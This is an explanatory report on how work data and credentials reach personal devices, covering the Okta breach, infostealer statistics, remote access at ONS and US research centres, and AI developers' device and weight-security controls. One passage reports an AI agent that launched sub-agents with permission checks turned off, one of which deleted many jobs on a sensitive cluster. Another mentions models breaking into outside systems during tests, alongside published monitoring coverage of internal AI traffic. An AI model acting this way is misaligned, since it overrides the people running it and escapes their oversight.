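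Between 28 September and 17 October 2023 the intruder accessed files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were recordings of browser activity that customers had sent to help Okta diagnose faults. These recordings can contain session tokens, which are codes a website gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. The intruder used such tokens to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. In late November Okta announced in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all users of the support system.

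Okta's customers noticed the breach before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and the security company BeyondTrust did so on 2 October. Okta missed the downloads for 14 days because its investigators were checking the log entries created when someone opens a file from a support case. The intruder had used a separate Files tab, which creates a different kind of entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that it linked to the intruder. Okta found the service account on 16 October and disabled it on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report.

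Okta has since stopped staff from signing in to Chrome with a personal Google profile on company laptops. That would have prevented the first step of the breach, and staff lose little besides access to their own bookmarks. It would not stop someone from typing the password into a private notes app. Okta also introduced a feature, which customers had to turn on themselves, that makes their administrators sign in again when their network changes. A token stolen from a support file should then be useless on the thief's network.

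### Copied files and copied credentials

A copied file exposes only what is in it. Anyone who found the Aberdeen documents could read those 39 pages, but nothing else in the council's systems. Pho's collection was enormous, but it could not include documents written after he last took material home.

An attacker who gets hold of a copied credential, such as a password, key or session token, can reach whatever it gives access to at the time, including files created after the employee saved it. The attacker may also find more credentials there. At Okta, an attacker used one saved password to open support files, then used the session tokens in those files to take over five customers' sessions.

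An employer can cancel an exposed credential, as Okta did when it disabled the service account and revoked the tokens. Aberdeen, by contrast, could remove its pages from the website but could not recover any copies people had saved. Cancelling a credential only prevents further use, so the damage depends on how quickly the employer discovers the breach. LastPass could replace its keys, but by then the intruder already had the vaults.

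DLP software built to stop file copying may not recognise a password that a browser saves to a personal account, because the password is only a short string of text. An attacker can also steal the login to a virtual desktop from the home computer. A second login check, such as a code on a phone, protects against a stolen password but may not protect against a stolen session token, because the website issues the token after the user has passed the check.

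This affects what can be concluded from surveys of people working from home. The LastPass engineer could have truthfully told HP that they had saved no work documents on a personal PC. Many more people in HP's survey had opened work applications on a personal PC than had saved work documents on one. Opening an application is weak evidence that files were copied to the PC, but fairly good evidence that credentials were. Signing in through a browser normally leaves a session token on the computer at least until the person signs out, and the browser may save the password too.

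### Work logins on infected personal devices

Infostealers let intruders get work logins from home computers without targeting a particular engineer. These malicious programs collect saved passwords and session tokens from any computer they infect and send them to whoever runs the program. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) warns that an infection on an employee's personal device could give an attacker VPN passwords, as well as session tokens that bypass a second login check. The infection usually happens on a device the employer doesn't manage. Criminals then sell the logins to others, who carry out the break-in.

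For the 2025 edition of its annual breach report, Verizon examined logs of credentials stolen by infostealers. It found that 46% of the infected systems with corporate logins in their stolen data were unmanaged. The 2026 edition cites that analysis when it discusses personal devices.

The 46% is a share of the infected systems that held a corporate login, not of all personal devices or even all infected ones. Its caption, quoted by the security company SpyCloud, is "Percentage of non-managed devices with corporate logins in infostealer logs", which could be misread as saying that 46% of infected personal devices held a work login.

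Another of Verizon's results shows that the true share must be lower. Verizon found that 30% of all the infected systems ran software licensed to an organisation. If these are the machines it counts as managed, then managed machines with corporate logins were at most 30% of all infected systems. They were also 54% of the systems with corporate logins, so systems with corporate logins were at most about 56% of the total (30 divided by 0.54), and unmanaged ones with corporate logins at most about 26%. Unmanaged systems made up 70% of the total, so at most 37% of them held a corporate login, and the real share could be far smaller.

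Nor does the 46% show that personal devices are more dangerous than company ones, since the other 54% were managed. To compare the risk, one would need to know how many devices of each kind hold work logins in the first place. If 20% of them are unmanaged, a figure of 46% among the infected ones means that an unmanaged device is about 3.4 times as likely to turn up in the logs. If half are unmanaged, it is slightly less likely to turn up than a managed one. (The 20% and the half are invented.)

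Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has newer figures on stolen logins in general, based on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by misusing credentials in 13% of the breaches, down from 22% the year before, and credential misuse played a part at some stage in 39%. The 13% figure fell partly because Verizon began to count cases in which an attacker tricks someone in conversation as a separate category. Without that change, it would have been 16%.

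Nobody can work out from the 13% or the 39% how many breaches began on a home computer. Both percentages exclude breaches caused by staff error or deliberate misuse, so a case like Pho's would not count. They also include logins from every source. Verizon says that how attackers obtained the logins is often unknown in simple attacks on web applications, where stolen logins are the most common method.

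Verizon also looked for leaked credentials among organisations that later suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. It found that 27% of the victims had no known leak within the year. Of the rest, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. Some of these leaks surely led to attacks, but the timing is weak evidence that any particular one did, because leaks are common. The small organisations in the data had a median of seven a year. If seven leaks fall at random across a year, at least one will land in any given 95-day period nearly nine times out of ten.

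In the offers that Verizon examined, criminals typically charged around $700 for access through an ordinary account and around $1,300 for access through an administrator's account. Where the type of connection was known, 44% of the offers were for a VPN, the kind of login that remote staff use every day. A thief can therefore profit from the login on an employee's home computer by selling it, even with no interest in her company. Most copied files, such as 39 pages of meeting minutes, would be much harder to sell.

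### Why the cases can't give a rate

A case normally becomes public only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a source and has a reason to publish it. There must be many exposures that never become public.

Discovering a breach can be a matter of luck. The Aberdeen files came to light because an employee searched for their own name. Verizon says private data that organisations put on public servers by mistake is typically found this way. Without that search, the files might have stayed online for years, unnoticed by the council. Breaches are also difficult to trace. Okta had full access to its own systems and a strong incentive to find the answer, but could only say which explanation was most likely.

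Breach counts have a similar gap. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. Its 2026 figures include 525 incidents involving lost or stolen devices and papers, of which 88 (17%) were confirmed breaches, down from 82% a year earlier. Verizon suggests this is partly because organisations couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data. If someone leaves an unencrypted laptop full of work files on a train, the files are exposed immediately, but the incident may never be counted as a breach.

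The published total is too low because some exposures are never detected. The published cases also make a typical copy of work data look more dangerous than it is, because people write about the ones that went badly. The LastPass breach involved one of only four people who held the keys to the company's cloud storage, and another case involved five years of an intelligence agency's secrets kept at home. An ordinary employee's login opens her own email and some shared folders, so a breach of it can do harm, but not on the scale of LastPass's loss.

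Most copies of work files on personal devices probably cause no harm that anyone notices. If between 5% and 20% of staff keep such copies, as the surveys suggest, a large country has millions of them. By comparison, very few breaches have been publicly traced to one. This rough comparison can't be turned into a probability, because the surveys and the breaches cover different people and years, and nobody knows how much harm goes unnoticed.

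Calculating a real rate would require following employees whether or not anything went wrong. An employer could already do part of this for credentials by searching infostealer logs for its staff's logins over a year and dividing the number of people found by the number of staff. The result would be a minimum, since some stolen logins never reach the logs that security companies collect. If the employer also knew who signed in from personal devices, it could compare them with colleagues who used only company laptops. Doing the same for files would be much harder, because researchers would need people's consent to search their home computers and private accounts, and people with more to hide would be less likely to agree.

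## Remote access to confidential research data

If work files can't reach an employee's home computer, nobody has to search for them there. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tries to keep files from leaving its Secure Research Service (SRS) unchecked. The service lets outside researchers study unpublished records about people and businesses. Some of these researchers now work from home, but the records stay on ONS servers, and a member of staff must check anything researchers want to take out.

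ADR UK, the partnership that helps fund the service, counts more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active, and 142 datasets (*Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, 2025). By July 2026 the service had 868 current projects, according to ONS. Staff remove names and other direct identifiers from the records, but someone could still recognise a person or a firm in the most detailed datasets.

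### From safe rooms to homes

At first, researchers could use the SRS only in safe rooms, which have supervised terminals and are in ONS buildings. The two current safe rooms are in Hampshire and South Wales and open from nine to four on weekdays. As demand grew, ONS also let organisations connect from their own offices if they met its standards for premises, governance and technology and signed an agreement called Assured Organisational Connectivity (AOC). Only four organisations had an agreement in March 2020, according to O'Donnell's *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service (SRS)*.

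When the first lockdown closed the safe rooms, ONS told researchers that home access was "not usually permitted because of data security concerns", but then temporarily allowed it for some projects. A researcher's employer needed an AOC agreement and had to accept liability for misuse, and the data owner had to approve each project. *ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) update* (South, 2021) lists the questions ONS asked about a project, such as whether it mattered to the pandemic response or the running of government, and whether a delay would put its funding at risk. ONS acknowledged that some research would have to wait.

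O'Donnell reports that around 200 projects came to use the SRS remotely, "many from home", while the number of organisations with agreements rose from 4 to 81. That number passed 100 by February 2022, according to ONS (2022). South counted just over 600 live projects in July 2021, so roughly a third may have been connecting remotely. But the 200 projects include people working in approved offices, and neither O'Donnell nor South reports how many researchers were at home.

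The temporary arrangement became permanent, and by November 2023 ONS's *Service updates* included home access in a new classification of datasets. ONS now uses three levels. Researchers can open Level 1 data only in a safe room, at a SafePod (a small secure room, usually at a university) or at a similar set of desks in London. They can also open Level 2 data in approved offices, and Level 3 data in approved offices or homes. A project with any Level 1 dataset is classed as Level 1. The employer's agreement must also cover home working, so a researcher with a Level 3 project may still have to go into the office.

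### One session at home

An economist at a Scottish university who wants to study wages from home first needs accreditation. She must have a relevant degree or three years of quantitative experience, complete a training course and pass a test. Accreditation itself doesn't prevent her from moving data to personal storage, but ONS can withdraw it if she breaks the rules.

A researcher working remotely has to use a laptop that her university provides, so the records never appear on her own computer, with its private backups and family users. The rule also guards against break-ins like the one at LastPass, which came through an engineer's home computer. The University of Surrey's *Security and Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) sets a four-month ban for using any other machine or bypassing the university's VPN.

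The university's VPN does little to prevent copying, but it makes a stolen password for the Secure Research Service (SRS) less useful, because a thief would also need access to the university's network. After connecting to the VPN, the researcher enters a login code from her phone. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began introducing this second check in 2023, according to *Support the SRS* (2023), about three years after it first allowed home access.

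After that she is not allowed to use the phone, so photographing the screen is forbidden. This is probably the weakest control, because she needed the phone within reach a minute earlier and nobody is in the room to check that she puts it away. A small hardware device that generates login codes would let her leave the phone in another room.

The researcher must also be at the home address on her registration form, and ONS forbids access from outside the UK. The address rule does more to keep strangers from reading her screen than to prevent copying. In April 2024, the University of Surrey clarified in its policy that home access excludes trains, airport lounges and conference venues.

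The analysis runs on ONS servers. The researcher can open individual records, run regressions and save files in a folder shared with her project team. The only authorised way to take a file out is to ask ONS staff, which rules out downloads, USB drives, home printing, private email, cloud folders and uploads to an AI chat account. She could still write a number on paper, but a screenshot would be saved on the university's laptop, where her employer could find it.

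### What the staff check

When a researcher asks to take out a table of average wages by occupation and town, a member of the support team checks it for small groups. If the figure for vets in one town is based on three people, each of them could work out a good deal about the other two. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) says that staff check every output against a minimum count of 10 by default. ONS chose that number because it protects people across many datasets and is easy to check. Data owners can set a different threshold.

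If a table hides small cells but gives a total, a reader could subtract the visible cells from the total to work out what is hidden, so the researcher must recalculate the total without the hidden cells. Regressions carry a similar risk. If one covers 5,000 people and the next covers the same people minus two, comparing the results may reveal something about those two, so the department also sets a minimum difference between successive regressions. A researcher can argue that a small count is safe, but needs the data owner's permission to release it.

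Since June 2024 the service has used a single level of clearance, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Researchers can keep a cleared file indefinitely and share it within the terms of the project. Before that, they could discuss some early results only with their team and had to destroy their copies of those results when the project ended, though ONS had no easy way to confirm that they did.

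### No published breach rate

ONS publishes its number of projects every quarter, but gives no count of breaches or suspensions alongside it. Under its governance policy, ONS investigates suspected breaches and may impose penalties, but the policy doesn't include how often it has done so. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) record that the panel agreed to re-accredit the service after a formal assessment. This is evidence that the controls met the required standard, but little evidence of whether researchers follow the rules at home.

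The closest to a published figure is in *FOI reference* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request in which ONS said there had been no data breaches linked to the use of its data in AI chatbots. The request seems to have been about ONS's own staff, so the answer may not cover outside researchers. It also covers only breaches involving chatbots.

Even if none of the service's 1,900 active researchers had a breach in a year, the true annual rate could plausibly be as high as 0.16%, or about three people. That calculation assumes that ONS would detect every breach, but its monitoring covers activity on its own system and can't detect someone photographing a laptop screen at home. Finding out whether home access adds risk would require separate counts for homes, offices and safe rooms, adjusted for how much easier misconduct is to notice in a supervised room.

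### A different set of rules in the United States

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) do similar work through 33 secure laboratories, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. Researchers sit at thin clients, which are computers without hard drives, and work on servers in Maryland. Some may also connect from home, and the main difference from the British system is that they can use their own computers, according to the US Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*.

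| | SRS at home | FSRDC at home |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | The employer's | The researcher's own, connected to a virtual desktop |
| Place | The registered home address | One approved workspace in the home |
| Phone | Only for the login code | Not allowed in the room |
| Checks | Continuous monitoring of the system | Activity logs, and a video inspection at least once a year |
| Who can refuse | The data owner, ONS or the employer | The agency that owns the data or the Census Bureau |

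The British rule protects better against malware on home computers, while the American rules do more to control the room where the researcher works. For example, FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lets people keep a phone with them and play downloaded music on it in the laboratories, where the Census Bureau has security cameras. In homes, where it has no cameras, the Bureau bans phones altogether. A yearly video inspection can confirm that a room has a door that shuts, but it can't show who is in the room on other days.

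The U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires researchers to begin their first project in a laboratory, then complete training on remote access and sign an agreement before they can work from home. If they move house, they lose home access until the bureau approves the new workspace. Under the law that protects census data, disclosing confidential information carries a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

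As of April 2025, six of the Census Bureau's partners, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, refused any home access. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics allowed it. All of them use the same computing system, so the refusals can't be due to differences in technology. The Census Bureau says eligibility for home access usually depends on the terms attached to the data.

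The rules have loosened over time. According to University of Oklahoma slides from 2022, home access was available only for data without federal tax information, but by 2025 most census data combined with tax records was eligible. The bureau may have become more confident after a few years of experience, but the policy change is weak evidence that breaches are rare.

### What it costs researchers

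Home access reduces travel more than any other burden. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) examines the Census Bureau's gradual opening of more research data centres around the country. The new centres led to wider use of the data, more articles in top journals and more citations, and some of the benefit reached researchers who didn't use the data themselves. Since having a centre in the same city helped this much, home access might help further, although the study didn't test it. Officials at the National Center for Health Statistics also considered it impractical to make people travel to a centre and planned a separate virtual system, according to FedScoop's *National Center for Health Statistics targeting fall launch of virtual data enclave*.

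Access from home requires its own agreement. Hutchinson, Corti and Thomas, in *Getting AOC connected to the Office for National Statistics*, say that this can be quick if the organisation is committed to it, but that otherwise a researcher can spend months finding the right people to sign. The University of Dundee's *Secure access to data* (2025) says that once the agreement is in place, the university's researchers can use the service free of charge at any hour, without booking. American centres charge access fees to recover some of their costs.

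Working from home doesn't shorten the wait for results. During the pandemic, ONS told researchers that clearing an output could take up to five working days. By May 2023 it was asking them to allow at least ten, and that November the recent average was close to 15. At that rate, an economist who needed three rounds of results for a paper would have waited about nine weeks. The single clearance level of 2024 was partly meant to speed this up. In Northern Ireland, the Honest Broker Service, which gives researchers access to health data, allows up to 20 working days for final outputs and five for conference abstracts (HBS, 2026).

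The delays affect security as well as convenience. A researcher who must wait three weeks for one table has a stronger reason to photograph it, just as the Canadian doctors photographed X-rays to save time. At home, only the phone rule and the threat of losing access discourage her.

Under the FSRDC handbook, American researchers also can't discuss uncleared results outside the laboratory, including whether an effect is positive or negative. Those who want to discuss only the direction of an effect can get a faster review. Even their own code must be checked before it leaves, and they may have to remove folder names and data values from it. TRACE, a research transparency project, notes that the centres discourage researchers from releasing intermediate results that won't appear in a publication.

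### How far the example carries over to AI research

Much of the SRS's design would suit an AI developer whose researchers work from home. The developer can keep model weights on its own servers, let researchers run experiments on them through managed laptops, and reserve its most sensitive models for secure rooms, much as ONS does with Level 1 data. Some proposals for securing AI research include similar tiers. Model weights are also far larger than a table of wages, so it should be easier to notice someone copying them out of the system.

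Output checking is much harder to transfer. As Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, point out, secure research facilities depend on people to check what leaves. South reports that the SRS cleared 2,000 outputs in 2020, or about eight per working day for the entire service. If 200 AI researchers each wanted to take out ten files, charts or code changes a day, they would reach 2,000 in a single day. (The 200 and the ten are invented, but a large laboratory could easily exceed them.)

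The checkers would also lack a rule as simple as a minimum count of 10. They can see which cells in a table of wages are too small, but nobody can tell by reading a file of several billion numbers whether it contains part of a model. Software could flag files by size or type, but a determined person could split a large file or disguise it.

The two kinds of checker would also protect different things. ONS checkers protect information about individuals, while the findings are meant for publication. A table can show that nurses' wages rose by 3% without revealing any nurse's salary. At an AI developer, the finding may be the secret. If a researcher discovers that a change to the training method halves the cost of training, one sentence describing the change could be worth more to a competitor than thousands of pages of logs. A checker would have to judge how valuable the idea is, and couldn't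 stop the researcher from remembering it after leaving work. The closest parallel is the American ban on discussing even the direction of an uncleared result, which would be very difficult to apply to people who solve problems by talking to each other all day.

AI researchers also constantly install and modify software packages, which would be difficult on the ONS service. According to ONS's pandemic-era guidance, the service couldn't bring in packages from GitHub or CRAN, two large public collections of code, and researchers still have to ask staff to import any files of their own. In 2023 ONS also restarted all its servers every Monday morning, which is a small nuisance for someone running a regression but would interrupt a training run that lasts for weeks. A developer could build a system without these limits, but it would then have to decide how to let new code in quickly without letting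 that code send data out.

The number of outputs is less of an obstacle if most of them never leave the protected environment. Researchers can look at as many results as they like inside the SRS, and American project teams in different cities work together inside the FSRDC system without asking for clearance. An AI developer could do the same by keeping code, experiment logs, documents and team chat in one protected environment and checking only what leaves it. Staff would then have to do nearly all their work there, including sending the quick messages to colleagues that they now send from their phones.

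## Remote work and personal devices at AI developers

Since 2025 some AI developers have published a good deal about how they guard model weights, but very little about where their researchers work or whose computers they use. Most other information about this comes from journalists quoting unnamed staff, or from outsiders repeating what staff told them. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

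### Laptops in cafés

In June 2024 Jeremie Harris, the head of Gladstone AI, told The Washington Times (2024) that people at leading AI labs were taking their laptops "to the nearest Starbucks and just hacking away on them". He gave this as one example of habits that would alarm security professionals. Gladstone, which advises US agencies on AI, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers during an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. It would not link any problem to a particular lab, because that might have exposed its sources.

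Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, but its published statement didn't address the cafés. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. The State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources it might use and said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

Harris described where people worked but didn't say who owned the laptops. A researcher who works in a café on an encrypted company laptop has access to work data but leaves nothing in personal storage. She does face some risks that she wouldn't face at the office, since a stranger could read her screen or grab the laptop while it is unlocked. Harris didn't say how many people worked this way or what they had open, which could have been a public blog post or the company's training code.

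Gladstone had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. If the model was stored on the laptop, the laptop held a copy of its weights. But the leading models of 2024 were far too big to run on an ordinary laptop, so these people were probably using small models, or using the laptop to control a large model on a server.

Gladstone also passed on a story about a lab's security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. That is bad reasoning, since a thief has good reason to hide what he took. The story is also weak evidence about the labs, because the newspaper heard it from Gladstone, which heard it from an insider relaying a conversation. All these claims are more than two years old and predate most of the controls described below.

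### Press reports about OpenAI and xAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted what its staff could see and where they could discuss it. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025.

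OpenAI's main change was to give people access project by project, which it calls "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could talk about it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also began to require fingerprint scans to enter some office areas.

Some staff found the limits almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system, according to McKay. Rules like these can give people a reason to copy data. For example, someone outside a project who needs one chart may ask a friend on the project to send it by private message. Nobody has reported that this happened at OpenAI.

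Accounts of the report differ on how far OpenAI cut its systems off from the internet. McKay writes that the most sensitive technology is on computers that never go online. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a looser rule, under which internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. Researchers would have to go to the office to use a computer that never goes online, but under the looser rule OpenAI could approve a VPN connection and let them work from home. The two accounts may describe different systems, since McKay also mentions the approval rule.

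OpenAI reportedly introduced fingerprint scanners and offline computers in response to DeepSeek, which it had accused of distillation, meaning training one model on the answers of another. These measures would not prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them. That explanation better fits measures aimed at theft from inside the company.

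Unconfirmed press reports in 2025 also said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked staff to install monitoring software on their personal computers. If the reports are right, they are better evidence of personal device use than the café story, because an employer has little reason to monitor a computer that nobody uses for work. They would still show only that staff access work from these computers. Monitoring software may record what staff do during working hours, but it doesn't remove the files they leave on the disk.

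### Two days at home in August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home on a Monday and Tuesday because its security contractor, Allied Universal, had warned that guards at Anthropic's offices might strike, according to People Matters' *Anthropic shifts employees to WFH. Here's why*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider. The guards' union had not called a strike vote, and it denied threatening to strike on those days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. The union later announced a strike authorisation against Allied Universal and another contractor, as 48 Hills' *Security guards protect billion-dollar tech companies* reports.

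The episode shows that Anthropic expected work to continue from home for at least two days, which is not surprising for a hybrid company. People Matters notes that many of Anthropic's job postings require at least 25% of working time in an office. Someone who meets only that minimum works elsewhere for nearly four days of a five-day week.

Anthropic's two-day closure doesn't show which systems staff could reach from home. The instruction to stay away would have been the same whether people at home could reach the company's model weights and unreleased models, only a few could, or no one could for those two days. Some people may also have put off work that they could do only in the building, which is easy enough for two days. A two-month closure would have been much more informative.

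### Anthropic's rules for devices

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that partly show whose computers its researchers use. It planned to buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers, keep them up to date with device management software and restrict access for any that missed critical updates. It also planned to give researchers tools that didn't need direct access to model weights.

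By May 2025 Anthropic had put into practice ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of stronger protections for its more capable models. Its report on those protections lists six ways an attacker might get at the models' weights, beginning with employees' laptops and phones. The company's defences include managed laptop configurations and a list of approved programs, which are the only ones that should run on company devices.

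The clearest rule is in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, where the company states that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing model weights. LastPass had no such rule at the time of its 2022 breach. Anthropic's rule covers only those systems, so it leaves open whether staff can read email, documents or team chat on their own phones.

The device rule doesn't mention location either, and a managed laptop is still managed at home. However, Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive systems from outside approved network locations, even if the person has a valid login, so that a thief can't use a stolen login on their own machines. A researcher at home would presumably connect to the company's network first, as the ONS requires of an economist.

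Anyone who needs access to the weights themselves must also get a second person's approval. According to the ASL-3 report, the employee identifies herself with a physical security key and gives a reason for her request. If a colleague approves it, she gets access for a limited time. This process works equally well from home, but the colleague approves the request based on the stated reason and may never see what the employee does with her access.

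Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which run to several terabytes. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second. Copying it out would take about 56 hours, which gives the security team more than two days to notice. A 50-kilobyte note explaining how to train a better model would leave in a two-hundredth of a second. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish its limit.)

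The same contrast applies to most of the company's published controls.

| Anthropic's control | Effect on a copy of the weights | Effect on a two-page note about a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Managed devices only | Keeps personal computers away from the weights | None, unless the note is on a system with the same rule |
| Second person's approval | A colleague has to agree to the access | None, unless Anthropic counts the note as a sensitive resource |
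| Limits on outbound data | Make copying slow and easier to notice | Almost none |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop staff writing weights to outside storage | None in the published description, which covers weights |
| Approved software only | Blocks much malware and many unapproved copying tools | None if she uses an approved browser or email program |

Anthropic has other protections for its research secrets, but describes them in much less detail. It says the ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The controls still apply to these people and would probably catch many of their honest mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights.

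All of this is Anthropic's own account of its rules. In May 2025 the company said it was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. Its Risk Report of August 2026 lists ten controls for protecting weights but redacts caveats to six of them without identifying which six, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has a good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether the rule on managed devices is one of the six.

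### New controls in summer 2026

The two companies published several more security measures in August and September 2026, after AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. These measures mainly restrict what the models can access, but some also restrict staff.

OpenAI was also preparing Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In early August the company announced better protection and encryption for model weights and tighter limits on network access. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, and fewer accounts with permanent privileges. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had restarted its largest training run once the new requirements were in place. Neither post covers employees' laptops or working from home.

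The same is true of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), although some of the changes it describes would affect a researcher at home. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and fewer people have permanent access to systems holding model weights. A researcher can therefore no longer upload a results file directly from a cluster to her private cloud folder unless someone has made an exception for that traffic. She may still be able to open the file on her laptop and paste the text somewhere else.

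Access can also depend on an employee's nationality. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic cut off its foreign-national staff from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under a US export directive of 12 June 2026, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June.

Anthropic has considered going much further and doing its research on networks with no outside connection. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes testing how this would work. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it has not published the result. It plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

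The size of that loss matters for remote workers. If a researcher on an isolated network takes 5% longer to finish an experiment, her company might accept the delay and ask her to come in for sensitive work. If she takes twice as long, managers will want exceptions, and she will have a strong reason to do part of the work outside that network.

### Published incidents and missing rates

Developers disclose some access incidents. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not access any model weights.

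According to the same summary, roughly 50,000 people work for Anthropic's human feedback vendors, and only the vendors vet them. These contractors use the models and judge the answers, which doesn't require a login to the systems holding the weights. The managed-device rule therefore needn't apply to them, and many could be working at home on their own computers.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because the jobs were missing, since its monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents. No work data left the company, but if an agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no missing jobs to alert anyone.

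In these posts and lists of controls, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how often work data reaches personal storage. Google, Meta or xAI may publish such a figure, but it hasn't come up in the discussion of laptops and home working. A useful measure would be how many times a month staff try to send work files to private accounts, per thousand employees, and what share of those attempts the company's software blocks. Akamai and Netskope sell products that count much the same thing for other employers.

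Anthropic already publishes figures on how it monitors its AI agents. In February 2026 it reported that an automated supervisor was flagging around 10,000 cases a week in its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and that a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts. In August it reported checking between 0.02% and 100% of its internal AI traffic, depending on the type. An attacker could learn at least as much about gaps in monitoring from those figures as from a count of blocked uploads, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the companies publish no such count for people. They may not have one. Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and having AI search them for worrying behavior by staff as well as by models. Such records might let it count copies of work data leaving its systems.

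Without a figure for how often AI staff copy work data, outsiders mostly learn about it when a case reaches court. McKay mentions the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. A researcher who emails herself training code to finish an experiment over the weekend is unlikely to end up in court.

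## What security frameworks would require of remote AI researchers

AI developers publish only parts of their rules for staff devices. The most detailed outside proposals for such rules come from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND (2024) set out how a developer could protect model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) did the same for insights, meaning the methods and design knowledge behind a model. A researcher could keep working from home under most of the rules for weights, but not under the strictest rules for insights.

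### Five levels of attacker

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the strongest attacker that the developer's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
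| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND puts disloyal employees and criminal groups together at level 3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The employee has far less money but already has a login. Levels 1 and 2 don't cover insiders, so a developer at level 2 is trying to stop strangers from using a remote researcher's login, but not to stop the researcher from misusing it.

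Nobody can promise protection against the strongest attackers. RAND defines a level 5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their operations.

### Weights stay on servers

At level 1 of RAND's framework, a developer trusts its staff to keep sensitive files on company machines. At level 2, it keeps model weights only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices, and checks its network for stray copies. A researcher at home can still use the weights by connecting through a VPN and confirming her identity with a hardware security key, either for every action or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. RAND also expects level 2 developers to forbid staff from using work devices for personal purposes or connecting over unprotected Wi-Fi.

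The server rule changes little for researchers who work with the largest models, which don't fit on an ordinary laptop anyway. It matters more for small models, which a researcher could easily download and run at home.

At level 3 even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work with them instead. They can use approved functions, for example sending the model an input and receiving its answer without seeing the weights. They can run any code on a server that releases very little output. Or they can work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. A remote researcher could use either of the first two methods but would have to travel for the third.

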